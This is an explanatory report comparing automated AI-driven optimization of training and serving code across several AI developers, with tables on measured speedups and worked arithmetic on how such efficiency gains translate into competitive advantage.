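Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up the training of a small AI model. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, made the training 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. Unless Mythos 5 also reduced the amount of arithmetic, the starting code must have used less than 1.5% of the chip's peak speed. A real training run has far less room for improvement.

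The test is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure savings at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, its report on the model's tests and risks, judged the model well below the company's engineers at AI research and development. The *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reached the same conclusion in September and found that the model sped up the company's research in line with existing trends. Improving a small program with a clear score is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on.

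Anthropic also restricts this kind of help for others. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, came with filters that detect attempts to speed up the development of leading AI models, such as work on pre-training systems, software that spreads training over many machines, and accelerator design. When a filter detects such an attempt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

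Such filters could make the best available model less useful for optimizing training at companies that pay to use other developers' language models. They should matter less to Google and OpenAI, which have strong models of their own. Anthropic describes the filters as narrow and does not list ordinary kernel work among its examples, so many searches like KernelEvolve's might not trigger them.

### Chip makers and research groups

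The method has also spread to several smaller systems. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that tests many kernels briefly, then measures the best ones for longer. On an Nvidia A100, its kernels for six operations ran at 0.88 to 6.72 times the speed of PyTorch. The largest gain was for a type of convolution that Microsoft later used in a production model. For multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, the search found nothing faster than PyTorch.

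The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese chip maker MetaX are among the organizations that developed Kernel-Smith, the system whose timing methods Du and colleagues describe. They built it on OpenEvolve and trained their own language models to propose better changes. The training examples were the individual changes that had improved a kernel most during long searches. In the same evolutionary search, their largest model achieved a higher average speedup on KernelBench than Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

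A smaller, 30-billion-parameter model from the same project outperformed much larger general models on MetaX's chips. This suggests that a chip maker can make up for a lack of public code by training a model on its own hardware. The baseline was again PyTorch's slower mode, which runs each operation separately. However, the maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for serving language models, accepted some of the resulting code, so at least part of it was useful outside the tests.

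Evolutionary search can discard a good idea because its first version is slow or contains a bug. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating ideas from code. A language model keeps a tree of possible optimizations and gives each a priority between 0 and 1. The system tries to implement the most promising idea until several attempts in a row bring no improvement. The model then revises its priorities, adds new ideas and removes poor ones. In one search for an attention kernel, it abandoned the idea of splitting up the calculation as a starting point, but later proposed adding it to a better kernel. The search found its fastest version on the 102nd test.

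Across several complex GPU kernels, K-Search's versions were on average 2.10 times as fast as OpenEvolve's, and 14.3 times as fast on one kernel for mixture-of-experts models. Its solution to a public programming task for the H100 ran in 1,030 microseconds, faster than all earlier solutions by people or automated systems. These results suggest that planning can help with complicated kernels, even though simpler searches did well in many of the comparisons by Xu, Gideoni and their colleagues. However, K-Search's budget counts kernels tested rather than tokens, so its lead might be smaller if both systems used the same number of tokens.

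### The results side by side

A dash in the last column means that no figure for the whole system is known.

| Developer | Component | Baseline | Gain | Deployed or tested | End-to-end saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Scheduling rule | Rule already in production | 0.7% of the fleet's compute | Deployed | 0.7% |
| Google | Tiling rule for a Gemini kernel | Experts' rule | 23% faster | Deployed | 1% less training time |
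| Meta | Kernels for an advertising model on MTIA | Not described | Over 25% more training throughput | Production result | About 20% less training time, if it holds for a full run |
| Meta | Kernels for the Andromeda model on Nvidia GPUs | Compiled code and chip makers' libraries | Over 60% more inference throughput | Production result | About 38% less machine time per prediction |
| OpenAI | Kernels for serving GPT-5.6 | Its own production system | Not given per kernel | Deployed | 20% lower serving cost |
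| OpenAI | Draft model | Earlier draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | Deployed | — |
| Anthropic | Training code for a small model | Code supplied with the test | 69.61 times as fast | Tested | None, because it is a test |
| Microsoft (Che and Peng) | Six kernels | PyTorch | 0.88 to 6.72 times as fast | Tested; one used in production | — |
| Intel (Wiedemann and colleagues) | KernelBench tasks | KernelBench's reference code | 2.3 times as fast on average | Tested | — |
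| University of California, Berkeley (Cao and colleagues) | Complex GPU kernels | OpenEvolve's kernels | 2.10 times as fast on average | Tested | — |

Only Google's and Meta's results concern training production models, and only Google's involve a leading language model. OpenAI's figures show that automated optimization can save a large share of the cost of serving such a model, but not that it could save as much in training, where the work is more regular and engineers may already have removed more of the waste.

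### How large a lead can such gains give?

The same percentage improvement frees more machines in a larger fleet, while the search for it uses about the same amount of compute. Suppose the search of 500,000 chip-hours from the earlier example makes a fleet 1% more efficient. With a million accelerators, the saving equals 10,000 chips and makes up for the compute used in the search in 50 hours. With 20,000 accelerators, it equals 200 chips and takes 104 days to do so. Some savings are therefore worth searching for at a large company but not at a smaller one.

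A company can extend its lead by keeping a gain secret. Google's scheduling rule had been in production for over a year when the company published it, so nobody outside could have copied it during that time. But rivals can still run their own searches, and the systems at Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft show that others have been doing so. Companies may also have larger gains that they have not published, in which case estimates from public figures would be too low.

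Meta notes that hardware generations change every 12 to 18 months and undo much of the earlier tuning. It plans an even faster pace for its own MTIA chips, with four generations in two years. At one typical input size, the data-preparation kernel from the earlier example was 3.23 times as fast as PyTorch on the second version of MTIA, but only 1.31 times as fast on the third. The third version supports more of PyTorch's operations directly, so the baseline had improved without any search. Scheduling rules for processors and memory should last longer, since they don't depend on the details of an accelerator.

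A developer with a good search system can retune its code for each new chip, and its lead then depends on how quickly rivals do the same. For example, if tuning makes a new chip 25% more productive, and one company finishes almost at once while another takes eight weeks, the faster company is 25% ahead for those eight weeks and level afterward. If the chip is in use for 65 weeks, that lead averages about 3% over its life.

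Savings can also add up over several years. For example, two companies might start with identical fleets. At the start of each year, the leader finds an improvement that lets its machines do 1% more work. The rival either never adopts these improvements or adopts each one a year later. The table sets each fleet's original output at 100.

| Year | Leader | Rival that never catches up | Leader's advantage | Rival one year behind | Leader's advantage |
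|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.00 | 100.00 | 1.00% | 100.00 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 102.01 | 100.00 | 2.01% | 101.00 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 103.03 | 100.00 | 3.03% | 102.01 | 1.00% |

Over the three years, the leader does 6.04 units more work than a rival that never catches up, or about 22 days of the original fleet's output. It does 3.03 units more than a rival that stays one year behind, or about 11 days of that output. If the leader finds no further improvement in the fourth year, the second rival catches up.

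Even the 3% advantage is small compared with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI measured that growth at fivefold per year, so a 3% gain equals about a week of it. A 25% gain, like the one Meta reported for training on MTIA, would equal about seven weeks of growth if a company achieved it across all its training.

A rival with enough money could cancel the 3% by buying 3% more chips, unless chips or power were in short supply.
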